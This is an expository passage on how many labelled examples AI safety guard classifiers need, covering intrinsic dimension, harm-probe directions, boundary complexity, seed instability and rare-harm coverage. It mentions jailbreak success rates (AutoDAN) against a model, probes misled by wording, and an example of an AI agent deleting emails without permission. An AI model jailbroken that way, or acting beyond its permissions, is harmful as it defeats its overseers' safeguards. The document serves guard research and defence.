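The best evidence that intrinsic dimension affects label needs comes from images. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied a version of the Levina–Bickel method to several public collections. A photograph in ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values, but they estimated the collection's intrinsic dimension at 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. Their estimate for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was 7 to 13.

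To test how dimension affects learning, the researchers controlled the dimension of the images. They used a generator that turns 128 input numbers into a picture, and made pictures of two dog breeds by varying 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of those numbers. They then trained the same neural network to tell the breeds apart, with increasing numbers of examples. When more of the input numbers varied, the network took more examples to reach the same error.

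In a second experiment, Pope and colleagues kept all 128 variables free and changed only the size of the pictures, from 16 to 256 pixels a side. The largest pictures had 256 times as many pixel values as the smallest, but the number of examples needed hardly changed.

Across four collections of real photographs, the number of labels needed mostly rose with the estimated dimension, but some learning curves crossed when there were few examples. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension matters but is not the only factor.

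The number of labels needed also stayed far below the number of cells. With two cells per direction and one label per cell, 26 dimensions would require 67 million labels and 43 dimensions about 9 trillion. Pope and colleagues point out that networks often learn to classify images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class.

Their checks also show how rough the estimates are. For 10,000 generated dog pictures, the estimates were 20 to 32 whether 64 or 128 variables were free. When they added random noise in 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the estimates were 136 to 197, although the true dimension had to be at least 2,560. For the original CIFAR-10 photographs, four methods gave dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96. The order of the datasets in the controlled experiments is better evidence than any of these numbers.

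### The dimension of prompts

Researchers can measure the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations across all the tokens in one prompt, or across a whole dataset with one point per prompt, usually its last token. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) report that the tokens in one prompt typically have a dimension of about 10, and a dataset has a dimension of about 40.

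The two measurements can move in opposite directions. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each prompt, the dimension within prompts rose. In earlier work that used one point per prompt, shuffling lowered the dimension of the dataset.

For a guard that gives one verdict per prompt, the relevant intrinsic dimension is about 40. Forty dimensions would mean a trillion cells, yet the performance of NVIDIA's guard levelled off at 5,000 examples. The guard can't have learned the policy cell by cell, so the boundary it learned must be much simpler than the worst case. However, the figure of 40 is for general text, and a collection of harmful prompts may have a different dimension.

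Viswanathan and colleagues also used dimension to detect harmful prompts. They estimated the dimension of each prompt's tokens at every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B and trained a simple linear classifier on these estimates. On three datasets, each with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, the classifier was right 90 to 94% of the time. Llama Guard 3 was right 53 to 80% of the time and ShieldGemma 52 to 67%.

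The detector works less well on short prompts, because a few tokens give a poor estimate of intrinsic dimension. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, its accuracy was 60 to 89%. In one dataset, the attacks came from a collection of jailbreaks and the harmless text from a general collection of documents, so some of the accuracy there may come from the difference between prompts and documents rather than between harmful and harmless requests. The experiment used a fixed number of labels, so it does not show whether prompts of lower dimension need fewer labels.

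### Directions for harm

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and text whose activations lie further along this direction gets a higher harm score. If probes for different kinds of harm point in similar directions, labels for one kind should help a classifier detect others.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They put the 55 lists of weights into one table and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. They defined effective rank as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the sum of the table's squared entries. It was 1 at every layer except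 the second-to-last.

The shared direction also affects how the model behaves. AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack, succeeded 94% of the time against the ordinary model, but only 50% of the time when Shah and colleagues pushed the model's activations away from the shared direction while it generated text.

But the model represents harm along more than one direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained, the new probes were also accurate.

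The training data may have made the probes look more alike than they should. Each kind of harm had only ten prompts, and the harmless examples for all 55 probes came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Any difference between the harmful questions and Alpaca's instructions, including phrasing, would push all the probes in the same direction. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples from the same data, but their combined accuracy averaged 65% on unfamiliar data, a mixture of harmful requests and school mathematics problems.

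### Whether probes detect harm or wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes of this kind mostly learn wording and format. They trained probes on seven language models, using Alpaca for the harmless examples and one of two sets of questions for the harmful ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but missed between 69.5% and 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a separate dataset.

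A naive Bayes model, a much cruder classifier that uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class, did nearly as well on the familiar data. Its accuracy was 84 to 100%, usually above 95%. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't require understanding harm.

Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on cleaned prompts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became a request for instructions to make bread. A good probe should have allowed all the cleaned prompts. The probes had caught at least 98% of the original prompts, but they also flagged 63 to 92% of the cleaned ones.

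To check whether the phrasing was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts in a different style. On the two sets with reported results, the probes then correctly allowed 83 to 100% of the reworded prompts. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

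These results may reflect the training data more than probes in general. When all the harmful examples come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, a classifier can separate them by a difference in style alone. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained classifiers on WildGuardMix instead. A linear classifier on representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 0.931 on HarmBench and 0.896 on XSTest.

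The objection still matters for label needs, because a classifier can learn a difference in style from very few examples. If the test data contain the same difference, the learning curve will level off early even though the classifier has not learned the policy. An early plateau is more convincing when the test items come from other sources. NVIDIA's curve is stronger here because it averages results from nine public tests, not just held-out examples from the training collection.

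### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The dimension of the data, the rank of a set of probes and the number of trainable parameters a task needs can all be small, but they mean different things.

| Quantity | What it counts | Example | What it implies about labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | Variables that describe how items differ | About 40 for prompts across a dataset | Exponential growth at worst, proportional growth if the boundary is flat |
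| Rank of probe directions | Distinct directions among a set of trained probes | 1 for 55 kinds of harm | How much one kind of harm may help with another |
| Dimension in parameter space | Adjustable numbers that training needs to fit a task | 1 for a linear model with a single training example | A possible route to tighter bounds, but no direct label count |

Suppose prompts vary in 40 ways, and the same flat boundary separates the forbidden ones from the allowed ones for every kind of harm. The data then have a dimension of 40, but the probes have a rank of 1 because they all share one direction. A developer who doesn't know that direction needs about 880 labels to find it, by the earlier calculation. If the developer already knows it, they only have to choose a threshold along it. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so the same formula gives (1 + 3) / 0.05, or about 80 labels.

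*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a version of this idea across languages. The researchers found a few harm directions using prompts in widely used languages. These directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages with little training data, but the right threshold was different. Adding a few labelled examples in the new language improved the classifier. For all three models tested, the learned directions did better than random directions with the same added examples. This is evidence that known directions make new labels more useful, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of the data's dimension.

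Dimension in parameter space concerns the model's weights instead of its inputs. In 2018, Li and colleagues proposed training a network while letting its weights change only along a few random directions. They gradually added directions until the network did about as well as one with all its weights free. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane through the space of weights is certain to contain a solution.

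Their simplest example is a linear model with D weights and one training example, whose inputs and target are all 1. Any weights that add up to 1 solve the problem, and these solutions form a flat surface with D − 1 dimensions. A random line almost certainly crosses this surface, so one adjustable number is enough and the intrinsic dimension is 1, however large D is.

By the same reasoning, a linear model with n independent examples, where n is at most D, has a parameter-space dimension of n. This dimension depends on the training set, so a small value may only mean that there were few examples to fit. It doesn't show that a classifier with those weights would work on new prompts. However, Araya and colleagues discuss how their measure could lead to new guarantees about performance on unseen data. Unlike the VC dimension, which depends only on the type of classifier, their measure also depends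 on the task.

### Linking dimension to a guard's label needs

Mohammad and Bayazıt come closest to connecting a low-dimensional description of harm with a learning curve. They found one harm direction for each layer of a language model and measured how far each prompt lay along each direction. They reduced each prompt's measurements to seven numbers, including how steadily the measurements rose from layer to layer, and trained a very small classifier on those numbers.

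With 100 training examples, the classifier's F1 on WildGuardMix was between 0.773 and 0.837, depending on the language model. It rose to between 0.835 and 0.865 with 1,000 examples, and to between 0.863 and 0.879 with the full set. As with NVIDIA's guard, the early examples produced most of the improvement.

Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that a classifier needs fewer examples to learn from seven numbers than from thousands of activations. Their results only partly support this. With 100 examples, a linear classifier without the seven-number summary scored just 0.003 and 0.006 lower on two of the three models, and 0.026 lower on the third. The method also used the labelled examples to find the harm directions, so it still had to learn in the full space of activations before it could reduce them to seven numbers.

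A statistical assumption made a much larger difference. To find a harm direction, the method has to estimate how thousands of activations vary together, and 100 examples are too few to determine this. It therefore pulls the estimate towards a simple pattern in which all activations vary equally and independently. Removing this adjustment lowered F1 with 100 examples from 0.796 to 0.521, even though the data and their dimension stayed the same.

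No published study appears to have estimated the intrinsic dimension of harmful content and tested whether it predicts how many labels a guard model needs. Viswanathan and colleagues measured dimension but did not vary the number of labels. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested different numbers of labels but did not estimate the dimension of the data. A direct test could follow the design Pope and colleagues used for images. It would estimate the dimension of several kinds of harmful content, train the same guard on increasing numbers of examples of each, and compare the learning curves. The harmful and harmless examples would need to match in style, or the curves might only show how quickly the guard learned to tell their sources apart.

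## How a complicated boundary raises the need for labels

The same 40-dimensional data can need hundreds of labels or a trillion, depending on the shape of the decision boundary. A boundary is complex if it bends a lot or takes many flat pieces to approximate.

### A theorem on boundaries that bend

Narayanan and Niyogi (2009), in *On the sample complexity of learning smooth cuts on a manifold*, proved that the number of labels sufficient to learn a boundary can depend on the data's intrinsic dimension and how sharply the boundary bends, without depending on the number of stored features.

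A length, τ, describes how sharply the boundary bends. If lines of equal length extend at right angles from every point of the boundary, τ is the length at which they first meet. For a circular boundary, τ is the radius, because the lines pointing inward all meet at the centre. A small τ means that the boundary has a sharp bend somewhere, or that two parts of it run close together.

The theorem applies when every label is correct and the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions. The surface may bend too, up to a limit set by a second length, κ. The items must not bunch together too much either. Nowhere may they be more than ρ times as dense as they would be in an even spread. The following number of labels is then enough:

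C·[ln(1/δ) + N·d·ln(dρ/ε)] / ε²

As before, ε is the highest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With this many labels, any boundary that stays within the limit τ and fits all the training labels has an error of at most ε. Narayanan and Niyogi do not specify the constant C, so the formula shows how the number of labels needed grows but cannot be used to calculate that number for a real project.

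The boundary affects the formula through N, the number of small balls that fit on the data surface without overlapping. The proof cuts the surface into patches so small that each is almost flat and the boundary crosses it in an almost straight line. Sharper bends require smaller patches. If τ is smaller than κ, halving τ halves the radius of the balls, so about 2^d times as many fit.

Narayanan and Niyogi also proved that no learner can avoid this kind of growth entirely. Suppose the data form 1,000 equal clusters of radius τ, all far apart. A boundary can then label each cluster independently of the others. With fewer than 950 training examples, more than 50 clusters contain no labelled example. A classifier can fit every training example and still get those clusters wrong, for an error of more than 5%.

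The limit on density also matters because, without it, items could be packed so tightly that even gently curving boundaries could split them in every possible way. The VC dimension would then be infinite, so no fixed number of labels would be enough for all data.

Learning can be hard even when the data surface has few dimensions and bends gently, if the surface is enormous. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) constructed gently bending curves that wind through exponentially many regions of a high-dimensional cube. They proved that learning even a simple neural network from data on such curves is exponentially hard. In the formula above, a curve this long would have a huge N, even though it has only one dimension.

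### Why errors collect beside the boundary

With the worst-case method of labelling one item per cell, errors can occur only in cells that the boundary crosses. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a square divided into a 100-by-100 grid of 10,000 cells. A straight boundary from top to bottom crosses about 100 cells, which hold about 1% of the data. Each of the other cells lies entirely on one side of the boundary, so one label is enough to classify all its items correctly.

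A boundary twice as long crosses about 200 cells, so the learner may misclassify up to 2% of the data. Halving the width of the cells brings this back to 1%, but there are then 40,000 cells, so the learner needs four times as many labels.

In d dimensions, n cells each have a width of n^(−1/d). A boundary of size L, meaning its length in two dimensions or its area in three, crosses about L·n^((d−1)/d) of them. Dividing by n gives the share of the data at risk, which makes the error about

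L·n^(−1/d)

If L doubles, n must grow by a factor of 2^d to keep the error the same. This factor is 4 in two dimensions and about 1,000 in ten. Halving the error for an unchanged boundary requires the same increase in n.

As the cells shrink, the remaining errors lie closer to the boundary. The classifier misses harmful items that resemble allowed ones and flags allowed items that resemble harmful ones. A classifier for chemical weapons content, for example, would probably raise many of its false alarms on advanced but legitimate chemistry questions.

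Labelling examples at random does little to correct such errors. In the square with 10,000 cells, 99% of new labels would fall in cells that the learner already gets right. Labels near the boundary help more, and the theory in *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) implies that their advantage grows as the boundary becomes more complex.

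The cell learner is a worst case because it uses no pattern in the boundary. *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2021) studies boundaries in the Barron class, which roughly means that in any one place they depend mainly on a few features. With n correct labels and the best possible learner, the error shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/3) when the dimension is high, and suitable neural networks can almost match this. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels, whether the data have 40 dimensions or 400. To halve its own error in 40 dimensions, the cell learner would need about a trillion times as many labels.

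### Varying dimension and complexity separately

In *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning* (2022), Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones tested how complexity and dimension each affect the number of labels needed. They made artificial datasets in which they could set both, and counted how many training examples a neural network needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

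In one experiment, the network had to tell two intertwined spirals apart. The researchers made the boundary more complex by winding the spirals more tightly, using five settings from 1 to 2. They raised the intrinsic dimension from 1 to 11 by adding random numbers unrelated to the labels. They also padded the data with zeros, which added stored features but no variation.

Kienitz and colleagues then fitted a regression to the 605 results. Each unit of winding added 168 examples, each dimension added 10, and each padded feature added 0.5, which was indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that complexity matters far more than dimension. But the winding varied by only one unit, while the dimension varied by ten. Across those ranges, winding added 168 examples and dimension added 101, so the gap is much smaller than the coefficients suggest.

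Dimension and winding multiply each other's effect. When the researchers estimated the effect of dimension separately for each winding, the regression explained 88% of the variation instead of 55%. By this second equation, extra dimensions barely raise the number of examples needed when the boundary is simple. The loosest spirals need about 7 examples in one dimension and 8 in eleven, while the tightest need about 16 in one dimension and 345 in eleven.

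The other artificial boundary was a staircase with one to nine straight segments. Going from one segment to nine raised the number of labelled examples needed by about 109, and adding ten dimensions raised it by about 62. Each extra dimension required about 3 more examples when the boundary was straight and 6 to 8 more when it had steps. The number of steps made little difference to this increase, so the staircase is less clear evidence than the spirals of an interaction between boundary complexity and the number of dimensions.

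Kienitz and colleagues also tested photographs, using cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and the digits 8 and 9 from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They couldn't make these boundaries more complex, so they simplified them by removing the 50% or 90% of images that a trained network placed closest to the boundary. They replaced those images with slightly altered copies of easier ones. They also added up to 150 dimensions of random noise.

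For cats and dogs, using the original images instead of the simplified ones raised the number of examples needed by about 10% of the training set. Adding all 150 dimensions raised it by only about 1.5%, which could be chance. For the digits, the increases were about 8% and 1.5%. After the researchers removed 90% of the images, the added dimensions had no detectable effect on either pair.

The spirals and staircases are direct evidence about the effect of boundary complexity, because the researchers controlled it. The photographs are weaker evidence, because removing images near the boundary also removes blurred, unusual and mislabelled ones, which would make the task easier even if the boundary kept its shape.

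When Pope and colleagues compared real photograph collections, those of higher dimension mostly needed more labels. Kienitz and colleagues found that these collections also had more complex boundaries, so either property could explain why they needed more labels. This doesn't affect the experiment with generated dogs, because Pope and colleagues controlled the dimension directly.

### Items crowded near the boundary

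Even a flat boundary can take many labels to learn if many items lie close to it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure this crowding in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*. They train a linear classifier, calculate the share of new items that fall within a thin strip around its boundary, and divide that share by the width of the strip and by the share of items in the smaller class.

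They tested the measure on pairs of image classes, using features from pretrained networks. Stretching the features to twice their width across the boundary moved items away from it, and the number of labels needed per class fell from 3.6 to 2.1. Squeezing the features to half their width raised the number to 8.5. Stretching along the boundary, which leaves the distances to it unchanged, made almost no difference. However, the researchers used all the labels to find the direction to stretch in, so some of the reduction may have come from making the right direction more prominent to the learner.

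In a separate test of 40 pairs of classes and four pretrained networks, crowding predicted label needs well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 when the examples to label were chosen at random. But simpler measures already provided most of this information. In a related analysis, adding crowding to the usual diagnostics raised the share of variation explained only from 73.4% to 74.9%.

Crowding also appears to raise the need for labels less than the cell calculation implies. In a two-dimensional simulation, error depended on the number of labels divided by the crowding measure, so doubling the crowding required twice as many labels for the same error. In the cell example, doubling the boundary required four times as many.

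Measuring a boundary accurately requires examples from every part of it. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* warns that a complex problem can look simple if the sample leaves out many isolated groups. Similarly, a learning curve could be flat on a small collection of harmful prompts because the collection leaves out such groups.

### Using and quoting hateful language

A post that uses a slur and a post that quotes it in order to object can share most of their words, yet many policies forbid only the first. The classifier's boundary has to separate such posts for every slur and stereotype that people both repeat and criticise.

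Researchers at IBM had this problem with their social bias detector, which flagged too much harmless text. Many of its false alarms were chatbot replies that repeated a stereotype in order to reject it. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe training new detectors on pairs of synthetic sentences written by a language model. One sentence in each pair asserted a stereotype, and the other discussed the same group without bias.

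The test set had 5,198 hateful statements, each with a reply that countered it. The table shows how often each detector flagged the replies and how often it missed the hateful statements.

| Detector | Training data | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four human-curated datasets | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Mixed | The same four, plus one small synthetic batch | 70.6% | 4.0% |
| New, small set | About 1,000 synthetic sentences | 43.3% | 9.4% |
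| New, full set | All the synthetic sentences | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Original, then new | Both kinds, in two separate models | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | Meta's own data | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Meta's own data | 1.8% | 16.6% |

In the two-stage version, the new detector checks only what the original has flagged. It can cancel false alarms but can't recover misses, so the miss rate went up.

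The errors were therefore mainly false alarms, and missing examples may have caused them more than a complicated boundary did. About 1,000 synthetic sentences cut the false alarm rate from 82% to 43%, which suggests that the original training data contained too few harmless mentions of stereotypes. The full set, hundreds of times larger, lowered the rate only to 37%. A complicated boundary could explain that slow improvement, but the synthetic sentences may also have differed too much from the real replies in the test.

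How complicated the boundary is also depends on the model's features. IBM's detectors had about 110 million weights, and Meta's guards had seven or eight billion. A large model may already represent whether a writer endorses or rejects a claim. If so, a boundary that twists around individual words in a small model could be nearly flat in the large model's activations. Nagireddy and colleagues did not measure the boundary in either kind of model, so this is a guess.

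### Separate boundaries for separate threats

What counts as harmful also depends on the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that gives a score near zero to a crude insult aimed at a chatbot, because its policy covers requests for harmful help but not abusive speech. A forum moderator would probably remove the same message.

A guard that enforces several policies has to learn several boundaries. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these boundaries interfere with each other when one model learns them all. It gives the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks the rules for agents, but a guard trained on hate speech or cyberattacks may classify the text involved as harmless.

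GuardZoo, a benchmark built to test the idea, contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, sorted into 15 kinds of harm. Three language models labelled every conversation, and human annotators decided the 12,327 cases where their labels differed. About 35% of the unsafe conversations involve more than one kind of harm.

The researchers then trained a specialist guard for each of five groups of harm, and compared the specialists with single guards trained on all five. The table gives the F1 score for identifying the kinds of harm within each group, for models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights.

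| Group of harms | Specialist, 0.6B | Single guard, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single guard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 0.944 | 0.806 | 0.936 | 0.831 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.814 |
| Physical harm | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Social risks | 0.707 | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.742 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.828 |

The largest gap is in agent safety, where the small specialist beat even the large single guard by 0.11. A lack of capacity in the single guard can't easily explain this. Interference might, but so might the specialist's easier task, since it chooses among fewer kinds of harm. The single guard also trained mostly on other data, because the three agent datasets make up only about a tenth of the conversations available for training.

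The advantage almost disappeared in the complete system, RouteGuard, in which a router model selects the specialists that check each conversation. With an eight-billion-weight router, RouteGuard averaged 0.710 across the kinds of harm, compared with 0.705 for a single guard of that size, and its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe conversations was 89.2%, compared with 89.0%. RouteGuard did better on conversations from two datasets held out of training, where its F1 for naming harms, pooled over all of them, was 0.530, compared with 0.464 for the best single guard.

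Mo and colleagues also replaced the specialists with five general guards that differed only in their random seeds. With a small router, the best version of this system had a slightly higher average F1 across the kinds of harm than RouteGuard, but RouteGuard was ahead with a larger router. The experiments show that specialists can help with some threats, particularly unfamiliar data and agents. The results are consistent with the idea that complicated boundaries need more labels, but they don't establish it, because the experiments didn't measure the shape of any boundary or vary the number of labels.

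### Retraining with a different random seed

When the labels leave part of a boundary undetermined, the position of that part depends partly on chance. The random seed sets some of a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Items whose classification changes when only the seed changes are therefore probably close to the learned boundary.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a public reference model. At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the items in four test collections. With a second model and a different training set, the figure was 23.9% across 16 versions.

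These figures, which the paper summarises as about 30%, count every item on which at least one version disagreed with the others, so the share can only rise as researchers add more versions. Retraining a classifier once would change fewer decisions. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3% of items for the first model and 6.9% for the second. The test collections were also unusually difficult, and classifiers would probably disagree less on ordinary posts.

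Some of the disagreement reflects unclear content. The versions conflicted more often on items that human annotators had also disagreed about. But they also conflicted on items the annotators had labelled unanimously, so an ambiguous policy doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Newer studies have not repeated this test on guard models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a guard's F1 varied little over three training seeds, but an average can stay stable while many individual verdicts flip in opposite directions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that chatbots sometimes switched between refusing and answering the same prompt. The average flip rate was 7.8% at the most predictable setting and 19.4% at a more random one. That randomness comes from how a finished model generates text, not from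 its training.

The disagreement between seeds also gives a rough idea of how many errors come from an unsettled boundary. When two versions disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is wrong. On ToxiGen, the reference model was wrong about 17% of the time, and pairs of versions disagreed on 6.8% of items. If the versions were about as accurate as the reference model, disagreements would account for around 3.4 percentage points of each version's error rate, or a fifth of its errors. On DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers, the error rate was about 42% and versions disagreed on 8.4% of items, so the share was about a tenth.

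In the remaining cases, both versions made the same mistake. A complicated boundary could still have caused some of these mistakes, if both versions smoothed over the same bend in it. But versions trained on the same data would also share a mistake if the data contained no examples of a particular kind of harm.

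## Rare and unlabelled kinds of harm

Labelling posts at random can easily leave coverage gaps, which are kinds of harm that a classifier can't detect reliably because it has few or no training examples of them. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, a million random labels yield only about 1,000 harmful examples, which have to cover every kind of harm in the policy.

If one kind of harm makes up one in 10,000 harmful items, a random set of 10,000 harmful items has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of containing no examples of it. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, collecting that set by random sampling would take ten million labels. For a 95% chance of at least one example, the developer would need about 30 million labels.

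A single rare kind of harm hardly affects the overall miss rate, but harmful content includes many such kinds, and together they make up a sizeable share of the total.

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in Google's search advertising, where an acceptable ad can become offensive next to a particular search. The paper's classifier is one of the last filters before the ad auction, and it removes about one in 10,000 of the ads that reach it. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 of those ads has a 90% chance of containing none that the filter would remove. Raters struggled to stay focused and consistent when so many of the ads were harmless. Larger models didn't make up for the scarce and noisy labels, and training on extra copies of the offensive examples helped only slightly.

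The researchers instead looked for ads with images or landing pages similar to those of known offensive ads. They also had a large model label millions of examples for the small model that runs in production. In a live test, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive ads at the same false alarm rate, as judged by another Google model. The test doesn't separate the effect of the similarity search from that of the large model's labels. A similarity search is unlikely to find a kind of harm that looks nothing like the known examples.

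### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The missing mass is the probability that the next item belongs to a kind that never appeared in the sample. A developer can estimate it without knowing what the missing kinds are. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimation method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

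Take n random harmful items and set one of them aside at random. The other n − 1 items are a random sample, and the one set aside stands in for the next item. Its kind is missing from the sample exactly when no other item shares it, which means that its kind occurs only once among all n. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

Let p_i be the probability of kind i. The expected value of this fraction is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all kinds, which is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 items. In a large sample, one extra item makes almost no difference to the expected missing mass.

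If 300 kinds of harm appear exactly once among 10,000 harmful items, an estimated 3% of future harmful items will be of unseen kinds. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of items. For 10,000 items, the typical error is therefore no more than 0.8 percentage points.

The estimate is less useful when the missing mass is very small. If no kind of harm appears exactly once in the sample, the estimate is zero, but a very rare and severe harm could still exist. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can keep the error small relative to the missing mass for every possible distribution.

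A developer can also apply the method to a random sample of all posts, harmful and harmless. A version in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) counts only the kinds of interest, but divides by the size of the whole sample. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 harmful ones, and 300 harmful kinds appear exactly once. Then an estimated 0.03% of future posts will be harmful and of a kind not in the sample, which is 30% of all harmful posts.

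The result depends on how finely the developer divides harm into kinds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses a safety policy with 46 sections, 29 of them on harmful content, which it divides into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. A sample could easily include all 29 kinds of harm but have no examples from hundreds of subcategories. The missing mass would then be zero if each section counts as a kind, but could be large if each subcategory does.

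The sample also has to be random. A developer who collects harmful posts from an existing filter gets only the kinds that the filter catches, so the estimate will probably be too low. Kumar and colleagues drew their training data from both the ads that users saw and the ads that earlier filters had rejected.

Even a good estimate of the missing mass doesn't give the miss rate, because a classifier may recognise a new kind of harm that resembles a familiar one, and may miss harm of a kind that appeared many times in training.

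### Whether classifiers need to memorise rare examples

When a kind of harm appears only once in the training data, an algorithm can fit that one label or treat it as noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an algorithm has to memorise such labels to reach the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data. By his definition, a model has memorised a label if it predicts the label after training with that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

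In a training set of n examples, a kind of content with a frequency of about 1/n will typically appear about once. Memorising that example's label improves predictions for every future item of the same kind, which raises overall accuracy by roughly 1/n. But a single example may also come from a kind so rare that it will practically never appear again, and then memorising its label brings no benefit.

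The algorithm can't tell which of these two cases a single example belongs to. If it ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones too. In a long-tailed distribution, kinds with frequencies near 1/n make up enough of the data for this loss to be large.

Feldman illustrates the argument with 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that about 17% of future items will belong to kinds absent from the sample.

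If there are ten equally likely labels and an algorithm can only guess on unseen kinds, its error will be at least about 15%. An algorithm that also doesn't fit the single examples will do about 7 percentage points worse. With two equally likely labels, guesses are right more often, so the minimum error is about 8%, and not fitting the single examples adds about 4 points.

Feldman also describes a follow-up with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing memorised examples from image classifiers' training data significantly reduced their accuracy. Removing a single unusual picture sometimes caused the model to misclassify a similar test picture. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts those results as support.

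The argument fails when a model can work out the label of a rare kind from other kinds. A single example then adds little, and unseen kinds cause fewer errors than the missing mass suggests. Guards built on language models can probably do this for many harms because, for example, a threat about an unfamiliar subject is still worded like a threat. Memorising also matters little if few kinds have frequencies near 1/n, and it can make the classifier less accurate if many labels are wrong.

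*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising can also help a model generalise, because the model can use what it memorised from separate rare examples to handle new combinations of them.

### How many test items each kind needs

Rare harms are also hard to test for. Suppose a guard misses a fraction p of the items of one kind. The probability that it catches all of n independent test items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a test with no misses. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the solution is

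p ≈ 3/n

Lenin and colleagues report a perfect score for their earlier guard, HaloGuard 1.0, on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts. By the rule of three, its miss rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3%. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmful test items with no misses, so showing this for each of 200 kinds of harm takes about 60,000.

In practice, 60,000 would often be too few. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% target, but it has a 78% chance of missing at least one of 300 items. After one miss, the developer would need about 475 items to establish the same bound.

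The 95% confidence also applies to each kind separately. If all 200 kinds had miss rates just above 1%, about ten of them would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 200 at once, the developer would need about 825 items of each kind with no misses, or 165,000 in total.

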